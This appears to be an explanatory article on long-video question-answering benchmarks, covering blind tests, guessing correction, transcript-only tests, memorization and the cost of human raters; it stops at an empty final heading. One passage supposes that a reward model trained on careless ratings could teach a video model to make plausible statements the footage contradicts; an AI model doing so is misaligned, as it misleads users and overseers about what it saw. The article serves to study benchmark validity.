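# Long-video questions that can be answered without watching the video

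## Long-video questions and the ways to answer them without watching

In long-video question answering, an AI model or a person answers questions about a video that may run for an hour or more. Researchers collect these questions into benchmarks, which are fixed test sets for comparing models, and take a higher score to mean better understanding of video. That interpretation is valid only if answering correctly requires watching the video, and often it doesn't. The wording of some questions nearly gives away the answer, and others can be answered from a single still image or the subtitles.

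This also matters to people who don't build benchmarks. Anyone who employs people to check a model's answers has to decide how much of each video the checkers must watch, and anyone who compares a model's score with a human score has to know what the humans saw.

### Items, keys and scores

An item is one benchmark question with its video, its answer options and its key, which is the option the benchmark counts as correct. LVBench, a widely used long-video benchmark, has 1,549 questions on 103 videos that average 68 minutes, according to Xu, Ghosh and Liu (2026) in *VideoDispatch*. Researchers in this field use "long" loosely, though. *One Ranking, Any Budget* (2026) describes the popular Video-MME set as 900 videos, with three questions each, that range from 11 seconds to an hour. Researchers who want only long videos use the 300 that last 30 minutes or more.

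Scoring is usually mechanical. Under the standard Video-MME prompt, reproduced in *Where to Look Matters* (2026), the model must pick the best answer and reply with only its letter. A program compares the letter with the key, and the model's accuracy is the share of matches. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar note in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) that the released scoring programs for the QBench-Video and EgoSchema benchmarks accept only a bare letter, so a model that puts the right letter in a sentence gets no credit. Free-text answers are harder to score because the scorer must judge whether they mean the same as the key. Piercy and colleagues had language models rate such answers from 0 to 100 and counted 80 or more as correct.

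Chance accuracy is the score expected from picking options at random, and it is 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. It matters because models can seldom leave a question blank. The prompts in *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of very long videos, instruct the model to make its best guess even if it is uncertain. Benchmark designers can lower the score that guessing earns. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has eight options per question, which reduces chance accuracy to 12.5%, and it also scores questions in groups of four. In one kind of group, a model with N correct answers earns (N/4)², so two correct answers earn a quarter of the credit instead of half, and random guessing would average about 4.3%. In the other kind, where the questions build on one another, only the correct answers before the first mistake count.

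A human baseline is people's accuracy on the same items that models answer, published for comparison. The comparison is fair only if the people worked under the same conditions as the models. *Video-MME-Logical* (2026), a test of reasoning about events in time, describes in fair detail how to arrange this. Three annotators, paid 50 US dollars an hour, answered a sample of 3,750 examples. They saw the video and the question but no answers, and they replied in the models' required format. The same program scored their replies and the models'.

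### What a model receives in place of the video

A model normally receives a video as a series of still images, or frames, taken at intervals, a method called frame sampling. By default, Google's Gemini models receive one frame per second plus the audio track, according to the company's developer documentation. Each frame takes up 66 tokens, the small units in which a model reads its input, at low resolution and 258 at high resolution. With audio, an hour of video comes to about 360,000 tokens at low resolution and roughly a million at high. A model with room for a million tokens can therefore take in about three hours of video at low resolution or one hour at high.

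Many experiments use far fewer frames. Xu and colleagues' system starts from 256 frames spread evenly over the video, or one every 16 seconds for an average LVBench video. In the tests for *Video-MME-v2*, where the average video lasts 10.4 minutes, GPT-5 received 50 frames, or about one every 12 seconds. Xu and colleagues note that dense sampling needs a long context, while sparse sampling misses short events. A model may therefore fail an item because the deciding moment fell between two frames, or pass one after receiving almost none of the video.

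The model can also receive the video's speech, either as audio or as a text transcript from subtitles or speech recognition. Published evaluations differ in whether they include it, so two accuracies on the same benchmark can come from quite different inputs. *Where to Look Matters* prints one Video-MME prompt with subtitles and another without, and *VideoOdyssey* has separate prompts for video alone, video with subtitles and video with audio. LongVideoBench supplies subtitles with its videos, but both *One Ranking, Any Budget* and Xu and colleagues tested their models on it without them.

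Newer systems make it even harder to tell whether a model watched the video. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode that Google launched in September 2026, in which the model chooses which stretches of a video to load, at what frame rate, and whether as frames, audio or transcript. In the sample output for a lecture video in Google's documentation, the model reads the transcript first, then loads frames to verify the slides. This is a sensible way to save tokens, but it also means that reading instead of watching is now a normal way for a model to work, so an auditor who wants to know what an answer was based on has to check what the model loaded.

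### What raters do, and why an hour of video is expensive

Multiple-choice answers don't need to be checked by hand if the answer key is sound. For free-text answers, people called raters are paid to judge whether a model's answer about a video is right, or which of two answers is better.

These judgments can be used to evaluate models. *Molmo2* (2026), which introduces a family of openly released video models, collected 450 mostly open-ended questions and asked annotators which of two models' answers they preferred. It ranked the models from these choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength *s* such that A beats B with probability *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

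Human preferences are also used for training. They teach a reward model to score new answers in place of the raters, and a second model then learns to produce answers that score well. In an experiment from *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a model wrote four answers to each training prompt, drawn from a pool of 50,000 prompts, and a reward model scored the four against one another. No person reviews those answers individually. If raters habitually approved plausible statements that the footage contradicts, the reward model could learn to do the same, and training would then teach the second model to make such statements.

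The instructions to raters vary with the form of the answers. For *VideoRewardBench*, a test of reward models, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had three annotators compare long descriptive answers, choose the better one or call a tie, and rate how strong their preference was. They kept a pair only if a majority preferred one answer. For questions about knowledge and reasoning, the annotators read the reasoning that led to a correct final answer, and the pair was dropped if any of them found a serious flaw. Videos longer than ten minutes were removed at the start.

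People may be tempted to answer questions about long videos without watching them because checking the footage takes so long. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) asked online workers to compare two answers whose evidence lay in two separate video segments of up to half an hour each, choose one, and defend the choice in at least 20 words. A model had already picked out the key moments for every part of the question and every sentence of the answers, and the interface underlined the differences between the two answers. Even so, collecting three ratings for each of 152 pairs took 87 hours, and workers' median times ranged from 7 to 11 minutes. At an average wage of $8.23 an hour, each pair cost about $4.70.

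If each worker had watched both segments in full, the same 456 ratings could have taken up to 456 hours and cost nearly 25 dollars a pair, not counting time to think. Islam and Song conclude that human feedback does not scale to long video and that AI judges are the only practical substitute. Their own figures suggest a possible middle option, since showing people selected moments cut the cost to about a fifth of what full viewing could have cost. But a model selected those moments, and the saving is only useful if the selection was good.

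### One cooking video, four routes to the key

Suppose that a benchmark contains a one-hour video of a cook making dinner for friends, with this item:

*Why does the cook put a second pot of rice on the stove?*

- A. A neighbour has borrowed the first pot.
- B. The first pot burned while the cook was chopping vegetables.
- C. The cook wants to compare two brands of rice.
- D. The recipe calls for rice of two colours.

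The correct answer is B. In the video, the cook puts the rice on at minute 12 and starts chopping vegetables at minute 15, with their back to the stove. At minute 31, smoke rises from the pot. The cook says, "I've scorched it, I'll have to start again," scrapes the black rice into the bin and leaves the pot in the sink. The cook puts the second pot on at minute 35.

Someone who has seen none of this would probably still choose B. A second pot suggests that something went wrong with the first, and the usual problem with rice is burning. The other options look like filler, and B is the longest and most specific. The language prior is what a reader can guess in this way from wording and general knowledge. The guess is not certain, but its odds are much better than one in four.

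A model does even better with a single frame. The blackened pot sits in the sink from minute 33 on, so a model that receives one image every 16 seconds has many chances to see it next to the fresh rice. The image doesn't show any chopping, but the model can still answer because only one option mentions burning.

One sentence of the transcript contains the answer. A reader could search the text for "scorched", or skim the half hour before the second pot, and choose B without looking at any picture. The vegetables don't come up here either.

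The question's writer presumably meant it to be answered by following events over time. A viewer who does this sees the rice go on, the cook turn away to chop, the smoke, and then the second pot. Only this viewer has grounds for all of option B, including the word "while". If the cook had finished chopping before the rice went on, B would be false, but the burnt pot would look the same and the cook might well have used the same words.

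These four solvers all answered B, so the benchmark gives them the same score. Audits find that ways of answering without watching are common in published benchmarks. One such audit, *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), covers questions that models answer from the text alone.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When people say that an item "doesn't need the video", they may have any of three questions in mind:

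- Can a solver guess the key?
- Does the item need evidence from more than one moment?
- Must a person watch the whole video to check an answer?

How much of the video a rater must watch to check an answer depends on what the answer claims and what the rater already has available. This is separate from whether a solver can guess the correct answer and whether the evidence lies in several moments, which are properties of the question itself.

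An item can be hard to guess without the video and still not test whether a model can follow an hour of events. Another item on the same video is "What temperature does the oven display show when the fish goes in?", with 180, 190, 200 and 210 degrees as options. The wording helps very little, so a solver without the video will do little better than chance, but a solver with the video needs only one legible frame. By contrast, the key to the rice item is easy to guess, but checking that it is entirely true requires seeing several moments spread over about twenty minutes.

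Piercy and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks sort their items into four classes: language-only, single-frame, short-clip and whole-video. Reporting results by class would show what a score consists of, a clear improvement on a single accuracy figure. But the classes should not determine how much footage raters watch. A "whole-video" label would describe the understanding an item requires, and a rater who knows where the evidence is may need much less footage than the solver did.

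For the rice, a rater with the right timestamps could check the pot going on, a few moments of chopping and the smoke in two or three minutes. Researchers use the term "temporal certificate" for the smallest set of clips that would convince a person of an item's answer. If a model answers that the cook tastes the sauce five times, the rater must find five tastings and make sure there was no sixth, which means going through the entire hour. The amount of video to check can also differ between answers to the same question. One clip is enough to confirm that the cook uses butter, but confirming that the cook never does takes the whole video.

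The most serious mistake is probably to think that a rater can skip the footage if the answer key is guessable. Suppose a model, answering in its own words, writes that the first pot burned while the cook was on the phone. The answer is plausible and half true. A rater who relies on the same general knowledge as the model will find nothing wrong with it, because only the video between minutes 15 and 31 contradicts it.

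## Testing whether the question text alone gives the answer

In a blind test, a model gets the question and the answer options but no video, and testers count how often it still picks the correct answer. A result well above chance means that the model can answer some questions from their wording or general knowledge. The test takes little compute because the model reads only a few dozen words per item. But differences in procedure can change a blind score by 25 points or more, so a published score means little without details of the procedure.

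### Running a blind test

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Send the model only the question and options. Leave out the frames, audio and subtitles, and also the video's title and description, which may contain the answer.
2. Tell the model that it must choose an option even if it is unsure.
3. Shuffle the options and keep track of where the key goes. Otherwise a model with a habit of choosing B does well on any benchmark that often has its key at B.
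4. Repeat every item several times, with the options in a new order each time.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance, working out chance from the number of options in each item.

The second step is there because some models reply that they can't answer without the video, and a scoring program marks that reply wrong. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang and colleagues normally asked models to use their knowledge and common sense to find the most likely answer. Earlier Gemini models often refused, so the researchers also told them that the video was unavailable and that they must make their best guess.

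Telling a model that it is guessing may also lower its score. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on three image benchmarks without the images. When the prompt was left unchanged, the model answered as if it had a picture in front of it. When the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess, the model scored lower on all three benchmarks. The comparison covers only images and one model, but it is a good reason to run both prompts on video questions and report both scores.

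The rule for counting repeats matters just as much. *DementiaCare-Bench* (Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o each of its questions about caregiver-training videos five times, with the options reordered. It counted a question as answerable from text only if all five answers were right, which would happen on about one question in a thousand by random guessing among four options. By this rule 49.8% of the 2,023 questions were answerable from text, yet GPT-4o's ordinary accuracy without frames was 80.1%. A strict rule fails to count many questions that a model usually gets right, because a model that is right four times in five has only about a one in three chance of giving five correct answers in a row.

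The opposite rule, which flags a question if any run answers it correctly, is much too lenient. Zhang and colleagues also ran a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ten times on each video question in a popular training set, and it got at least one answer right on 74.5% of them. Random guessing among four options would do so on 94% of questions, so the figure is no evidence of leakage. The 7.1% of questions that the model got right all ten times are better evidence.

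Blind accuracy clearly below chance usually points to a fault in the scoring. When Piercy and colleagues ran QBench-Video without video, its released scorer gave 17.3%, although chance is 37.3%. A more lenient scorer gave 50.8% for the same answers. The released scorer accepts only a bare letter, and the model had put its letter in parentheses 562 times out of 868. Missing answers cause a similar problem. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, got no usable answer from one model on 53 of 600 Video-MME questions and counted these as wrong in the overall results. An audit should report refusals, missing answers and unreadable answers separately, so that readers can see how much of a low score each explains.

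### What frontier models score without video

Zhang and colleagues gave seven frontier models the questions and options, without the videos, from Video-MME and two benchmarks that test expert knowledge, Video-MMMU and MMVU. Every model did far better than chance on all three. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 58.2% on Video-MME, 61.1% on Video-MMMU and 63.4% on MMVU. Even language models that cannot process images did well. GPT-OSS-120B reached 45.0% on Video-MME, about the same as GPT-5-mini without video and more than the 39.9% that Video-LLaVA, an early video model, scored with video.

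The researchers describe four kinds of cue that let a model answer from the text alone, with an example of each from Video-MME. The first is wording that singles out an option. In one question about a place, the wrong options include "under a car" and "in a factory", while the correct answer is "on the back of a Spider-Man who has four robotic arms", a detail unlikely to be invented for a wrong option. External knowledge helps with a question about which item is not in a makeup bag, because a sleep mask is the only option that isn't a cosmetic or a tool for applying one. Elimination works on a question about why someone hits a car with a hammer, because the only sensible purpose listed is to show how solid the car is. The researchers call the fourth kind imagined content. Asked why a man is angry, a model may make up a conversation in which a woman called him "moonpie", which is the correct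 answer.

Imagined content is hardly a cue, though. If nothing in the text favours the answer, the model has made a lucky guess and invented a story to go with it. This can easily happen, as with an LVBench item that Piercy and colleagues reprint. The question is "How many hostesses are there?", and the options are 5, 1, 3 and 2. The model chose 3 without the video and was right. In a raw blind score, this counts as a question that can be answered without the video.

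There is a standard way to estimate how many of the correct answers were luck. Suppose that a solver knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and picks at random on the rest. If chance accuracy is *c*, its accuracy *p* will be

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and so *k* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

For Gemini 3.1 Pro on Video-MME, this gives (0.582 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 44%. For GPT-5, which scored 48.2%, it gives about 31%. The table lists the text-only accuracies that Zhang and colleagues measured, in percent, with the estimated share of questions answered without guessing in parentheses.

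| Model | Video-MME | Video-MMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 (29) | 38.6 (32) | 46.6 (33) |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.2 (27) | 37.9 (31) | 53.3 (42) |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 (31) | 41.0 (35) | 57.1 (47) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.7 (30) | 44.3 (38) | 55.4 (44) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 (35) | 52.7 (48) | 61.0 (51) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 (38) | 52.7 (48) | 60.6 (51) |
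| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 (44) | 61.1 (57) | 63.4 (54) |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40 to 60% of the questions in these benchmarks can be answered from text alone. That range is a fair summary of the accuracies, since 15 of the 21 fall within it and the others are close. But it is too high as an estimate of the share of questions that can be answered from text, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. The gap is largest for Video-MME, where estimates corrected for guessing run from 27 to 44%. The correction matters less for Video-MMMU because its questions have about ten options on average, so a guess is less likely to be right.

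The estimate is rough. It is exact only if the solver either knows an answer or has no idea, is always right when it knows, and spreads its guesses evenly over all the options. Real solvers often have partial knowledge. A solver that can rule out two of the four reasons for the second pot of rice, and guesses between the other two, will be right half the time. If every item were like that, the formula would count a third of the answers as known, although the solver knew none of them. The formula can also underestimate what a solver knows from the text. If question writers choose wrong options that sound more likely than the truth, a solver without the video does worse than chance on those items, which lowers the estimate. So 44% is best read as a score equivalent to knowing 44% of the answers and guessing the rest.

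The correction also applies to the benchmark as a whole and can't identify the individual questions that leak their answers. Repeating the test with shuffled options helps identify them, but not completely. A model that tends to guess three whenever the answer is a number will pick "3 hostesses" in every run, whatever its letter, and will pass even a strict test by guessing. Testing with several unrelated models reduces this risk, since they are less likely to share a tendency like this. Lee compared three models and found that they agreed fairly well on which types of question need the video but only weakly on which individual questions do.

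On knowledge benchmarks, a high blind score may reflect the model's prior knowledge rather than a fault in the wording. Zhang and colleagues found that external knowledge was the most common kind of cue in Video-MMMU and MMVU. A model with prior knowledge of a lecture's subject can answer questions about it without the video. Such questions may work well in an exam, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the video.

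### How much accuracy remains when the video is gone

A blind score is easier to interpret alongside the same model's score with the video. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with and without the video on six benchmarks. As a control, they also gave the model a black, silent video of the same length. In a second control, they used no model and applied only simple rules to the text. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

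| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | No video | Black video | Full video | Above-chance accuracy that remains without video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 86.7 | 30 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 80.6 | 46 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 | 84.1 | 26 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 53.5 | 74.7 | 32 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 82.6 | 12 |
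| Video-MME-v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 68.2 | 25 |

On LVBench, the model scored 15.4 points above chance without the video and 59.1 points above chance with it, so about a quarter (26%) of its above-chance score did not depend on the video. Correcting the benchmark's faulty answer keys barely changes either score. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, an audit of questions about traffic accidents, calls the above-chance score without the video the Blind Gap (15.4 points here) and the increase from adding the video the Visual Gain (43.7 points here).

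Piercy and colleagues also report that the model keeps roughly half of its full accuracy without video. This raw figure overstates the problem because it includes answers the model would get right by guessing at random. After correction for chance, the average is 29%. Asadi and colleagues report that four frontier models retained 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images or frames, on average over six benchmarks that include Video-MME and Video-MMMU. This figure is also a ratio of raw accuracies, so it has the same problem. On a four-option test, a model that scores 75% with the images and guesses at random without them would retain a third of its accuracy.

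A question's wording can give away the answer however long the video is. Benchmarks differ widely in how much accuracy drops when the model isn't given the video, and these differences have little to do with video length. The drop is smallest on EgoSchema, whose videos are three minutes long, and near the middle on LVBench, whose videos average over an hour.

Scores with the black video were within about four points of scores with no video, so the blind advantage doesn't depend on how testers remove the video. Rerunning the no-video test five times gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, which rules out a lucky run.

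Piercy and colleagues also ran the reverse of a blind test, in which they gave the model the video, hid the question and options, and told it to name a letter. It scored at most half a point above chance on any benchmark, so the answer keys have no letter pattern that the model could exploit. But this control can't separate the effect of the question from that of the options, because it removes both. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, showed a model only the options, and it beat chance by a significant margin on 78 of 115 benchmarks.

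Lee's results on another benchmark, MVBench, more directly separate the effect of answer-letter patterns from that of wording. With a black screen, models correctly answered 86% of the questions about scene transitions but only 28% of those about changes of state. The correct answers to the state-change questions are less evenly spread across the letters (44% are A, against 36% for scene transitions), so models exploiting letter patterns should have done better on them. Lee attributes the higher score on scene transitions to the questions naming the thing they ask about.

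Five simple rules show how much a mechanical solver can get from the text: choose the option that shares the most words with the question, the longest option, the shortest, the one least like the others, or the one most like them. The best rule beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points, depending on the benchmark. For example, one EgoSchema question asks about work with a "clay mould", and only one option mentions a clay mould. Piercy and colleagues picked the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results, so a solver that had to choose its rule in advance would do somewhat worse. The language model did better than the rules in every case, so it also uses what the words mean or what it knows about the world.

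Removing the options makes blind guessing much harder. *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very brief events, has both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Without video, six models answered only 1.3 to 11.0% of the open-ended questions correctly. They did better on the multiple-choice questions, even though they got credit only if they answered correctly under every option order tested. An event count or a small action is easier to pick from a list than to guess without options.

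The blind test shows that a model can answer an item from its text, but the model may well still use the video when it has access to it. Zhang and colleagues observe that newer and larger models mostly improve without video, while the extra accuracy from video often stays flat or shrinks. They take this as a sign that progress in understanding video is slower than it looks, and they may be right. But the gain from video can shrink even while a model's vision improves, because an item stops adding to that gain once the model can answer it from text alone.

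Models sometimes do worse with the video than without it. One NExT-QA question asks how a girl picks up cooked food, and the correct answer is with tongs. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered correctly without the video but chose "with her hands" when it had the video. On DementiaCare-Bench, Sheikholeslami and colleagues found that six of twelve models scored highest with no frames. A high score on such a benchmark reflects knowledge of dementia care more than what a model can see.

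### Why blind filters age

Many benchmark designers filter their questions before publication with a blind test, in which a model sees the questions but not the videos. For *Video-MME*, Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave the text of their questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, and sent those it could answer back to the annotators for revision. An example is a question about the biggest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022, which anyone who follows football would know was winning the World Cup. They report that the model's accuracy in this "question-only setting" was below 15%.

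The 15% score should have raised suspicion, since random picks among four options give 25%. When Zhang and colleagues retested Gemini 1.5 Pro on Video-MME with their prompt against refusals, it scored 41.4%. They attribute the difference to refusals in the original test. That is possible, but the model would have had to refuse about 64% of the questions to score 15%, assuming that it was right 41.4% of the time when it answered and that every refusal counted as wrong.

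The model may also never have seen the options, since "question-only" could mean that they were left out. In that case the 25% chance level doesn't apply and a score below 15% is not surprising, but the filter was then a weaker check, because models do see the options in the published benchmark. A third explanation is that the score was measured after every question the model could answer had been removed. That would push the score below chance, but the same model should then have done badly in the retest too, and it didn't. Refusals and missing options remain the more likely causes, perhaps together. Either way, the filter missed many questions it should have caught.

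Even a perfect filter goes out of date, because it removes only the questions that one model could answer blind at the time. On the same Video-MME questions, blind accuracy rose from 41.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for chance, the share of questions whose answers the model knew doubled from 22% for the first model to 44% for the last. Later models know more facts and are better at ruling out weak options. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer the newest model, so 58.2% is better treated as a lower limit on what a model can now score blind.

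The choice of filter model matters for the same reason. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), a benchmark about what people wearing cameras did and where they put things, reports a blind accuracy of 23.8% on 1,017 four-option questions, which is about chance. This is encouraging and plausible, since general knowledge rarely reveals what a particular person did or where they put something. But the result comes from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On Video-MME, the similarly small Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 39.2% without video, which corresponds to 19% known, less than half the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Testing with a small model can reveal that a benchmark leaks, but it can't rule out that a stronger model would score above chance without the video.

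DementiaCare-Bench shows the same weakness in individual questions. Sheikholeslami and colleagues labelled a question as needing ordered video if GPT-4o could pass it only with the frames in order. On a held-out part of the benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B, given no frames, correctly answered 55.3% of the questions with this label. The strict five-run rule explains some of this, because a question that GPT-4o answered correctly without frames in four of five runs could still receive the label. The label also depends on what GPT-4o in particular could not do, and other models have different knowledge. Sheikholeslami and colleagues recommend using a panel of models instead of one.

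Reports of a blind result should name the model, the prompt and the date, because the test needs repeating as models change. Anyone who relies on an older benchmark can rerun the test with a current model in an afternoon.

### Prior knowledge or memorized test items

Another possible explanation for high blind scores is memorization. Most benchmarks are public, along with their answer keys, so a model may have been trained on them and may be reproducing memorized answers instead of working them out from the question text. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a factor that could make the problem worse. Piercy and colleagues do not claim that their results show memorization, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the models' training data.

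A single question rarely shows how a model was able to answer without the video. LVBench asks what colour of coat Melania Trump wore at the meeting in Helsinki, and Gemini 3.6 Flash answers "yellow" without the video. It may know this from news reports about the 2018 summit, from a description of this particular video, or from having seen the question with its answer key. Any of these would produce the same answer in a blind test.

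Some evidence limits how much memorization can explain. The simple rules involve no memorization, yet they beat chance on all six benchmarks. Stronger evidence comes from a model older than the benchmark. Fu and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in the paper that introduced Video-MME, so the model existed before the questions were public, and the 41.4% it later scored without the video is hard to attribute to memorization. This suggests that at least half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's apparent ability to answer without the video was achievable by a model that had never seen the questions. However, the retest came long after the original test, and companies sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the retested version may have been trained on the questions.

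Asadi and colleagues closed this gap with an experiment on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small text-only model, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed, then tested it on held-out questions. Without seeing an X-ray, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It can't have memorized the test questions, because they were held out of this training and Qwen2.5 was released about nine months before the benchmark. It had learned how the people or programs behind the benchmark write questions and choose answers. This differs from both ordinary knowledge of the world and memory of particular items, and a frontier model could pick it up from the public part of any benchmark.

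The same researchers found that, without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. They see this as a sign that models have learned the structure of these datasets, partly from leaked test items. The result suggests that the model had encountered the benchmarks before, but it can't show whether the model memorized individual answers or learned only the general style.

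Shuffling the options does little to show whether a model has memorized the answers. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the options of training-set questions in blind tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, they sorted the questions the same way 97% of the time. This rules out memorized answer letters, but a model that has memorized the wording of the right answer will find it in any position.

A better test uses questions whose answers can't be guessed from general knowledge. Another LVBench item asks how often two contestants circle each other between 10:20 and 10:34, with 20, 8, 18 and 13 as options. The key is 13. Gemini 3.6 Flash chose 18 both with and without the video, so it evidently hadn't memorized this item. An auditor could collect a few hundred such items and see whether blind accuracy on them exceeds chance. Removing the options would make the test stronger, since a model that produces the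 correct arbitrary number from the question alone has probably seen the item before. The most convincing check, which also takes the most work, is to have the same writers produce new, unpublished questions on similar videos and compare the blind scores. If priors explain the old score, the new one should be about as high.

Whether a model infers an answer from its priors and the question's wording or has memorized it, the answer isn't evidence that the model watched the video. The distinction matters for human raters, who may share a model's priors, as with the burnt rice, but won't have memorized the LVBench keys. It also determines the remedy, since rewriting the options can remove a clue in the wording, but only questions the model has never seen can rule out memorization.

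## Testing how much subtitles and transcripts give away

In a transcript-only test, a model or person gets the question, the options and the video's speech as text, but no pictures. Reading a transcript takes little compute. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) reports a median transcript length of 1,539 tokens in Video-MME, roughly what a Gemini model uses for 23 low-resolution frames. If the transcript is enough to answer an item, a correct answer is no evidence that the solver looked at the pictures.

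### Four inputs to compare

A complete test gives the same solver the same items with four different inputs:

1. the question only
2. the question and the transcript
3. the question and the silent video
4. the question, the video and the transcript

Some evaluations run only the last two, and the gain from adding subtitles to the video is easy to misread. Suppose that a solver can answer a share *e* of the items from either source alone, *t* only from the transcript, *v* only from the pictures, and *b* only by combining the two. Leaving guesses aside, its scores will be

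- transcript only: *e* + *t*
- silent video: *e* + *v*
- both: *e* + *t* + *v* + *b*

Adding the transcript to the video therefore raises the score by *t* + *b*. This gain excludes *e*, which the transcript could answer alone, and includes *b*, which also requires the video. Suppose a model scores 60% on silent video and 80% with subtitles. The transcript alone would score 80% if the 20 added points are all *t* and the other 60 are all *e*, but 0% if the 20 are all *b* and the 60 are all *v*.

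An auditor who also has the transcript-only score can estimate the minimum share of items that can be answered from either source alone. Adding the transcript-only and video-only scores and subtracting the combined score gives *e* − *b*, where *e* is the share answerable from either source alone and *b* is the share that needs both. Since *b* can't be negative, *e* is at least as large as the result. The scores need correcting for guessing first, and the calculation assumes that adding a second source never makes a solver miss an item it had right. Some of these items may need neither source, so the question-only test is also needed to identify them.

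Many videos have no subtitles, so all four scores should cover only the items that have a transcript. The frames should be the same with and without the transcript. The auditor should record whether the text came from human subtitlers or speech recognition, and whether the model received text or the original audio, which also carries tone of voice, music and noises.

### People who had only the subtitles

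Researchers seldom run this comparison on people, but Lei, Yu and colleagues (2018) did in *TVQA*, using questions about clips from six television series. Each question had five options, so chance accuracy was 20%. Different groups of workers received different inputs. No worker saw the same question with two inputs, and none had written the questions. They got 32.6% right from the question alone, 62.0% from silent video, 73.0% from subtitles and 89.4% from video with subtitles.

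Lei and colleagues conclude that answering correctly requires both visual and textual understanding. In *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) look at the same four numbers and suspect instead that many of the questions can be answered from either the video or the text alone.

The calculation above partly supports Lei and colleagues. After correction for guessing, people knew about 66% of the answers from subtitles, 52% from silent video and 87% from both, so at least 32% of the items were answerable from either source alone. Roughly half of those could be items that need neither source, since the question-only score corresponds to 16% known, which Lei and colleagues attribute to people knowing the shows. But they are right that the pictures matter, because adding them to the subtitles raised accuracy by 16 points. The scores can't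 show that people had to combine the two sources, because a set in which half the items need only the dialogue and half need only the pictures would also produce its best score with both.

The clips last only 60 to 90 seconds, which probably makes the subtitles seem more useful than they would be for a longer video. For example, the question writers were asked for questions like "What was House saying before he leaned over the bed?" A reader can't tell from the text when he leaned, but a minute of dialogue has few lines to choose from, and the answer options narrow them further. With an hour of dialogue, the reader would have far more to rule out.

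### Items answerable from either source

Park and colleagues tested their suspicion by giving GPT-4 Turbo each item three times, once with only the subtitles, once with only the pictures and once with both. A correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The pictures' contribution to an item is the result with both sources minus the result with subtitles alone, and the subtitles' contribution is the result with both minus the result with pictures alone. An item needs both sources if both contributions are 1, meaning that the model answered correctly only when given both.

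| Share of items (%) | TVQA | LifeQA | AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with every input | 35.1 | 36.3 | 78.5 |
| Right with subtitles, wrong with pictures | 22.0 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
| Right with pictures, wrong with subtitles | 33.9 | 33.6 | 11.7 |
| Right only with both | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Wrong with every input | 7.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

The first two rows add up to the share of questions the model got right from subtitles alone, about 57% for TVQA and 56% for LifeQA, a set of questions about everyday YouTube videos. AVQA is about the sounds that objects make, and in place of subtitles the researchers used short labels naming the sound, such as "civil defense siren". Such a label can itself be the answer, so the AVQA column shouldn't count as a result about speech.

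Reading the first row as "answerable from either source" has two problems. Park and colleagues ran no question-only test, so the row also contains every item the model could answer from the wording or from knowing the show. They also used one model, and another might sort the items differently, although a small check with several models gave the same general picture.

The measured share of items that need both sources is probably too low. In the researchers' example, the pictures leave two plausible options and the subtitles leave three. A solver that guesses among the plausible options will fail with each source alone only one time in three (½ × ⅔), so two out of three such items would be counted in another row. If all the items that need both sources were like this one, their true share in TVQA would still be only about 6%. Four people who answered 197 TVQA questions found none that needed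 both sources among the items on which they agreed.

Question writers' labels are a poor substitute for this test. According to Park and colleagues, LifeQA's creators classed over 60% of their questions as visual, 29% as speech and 10% as both. Yet people who heard only the sound answered 63.4% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the pictures. "Where are they located?" looks like a visual question, but the conversation or background noise may reveal the answer.

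### Transcript-only scores on long videos

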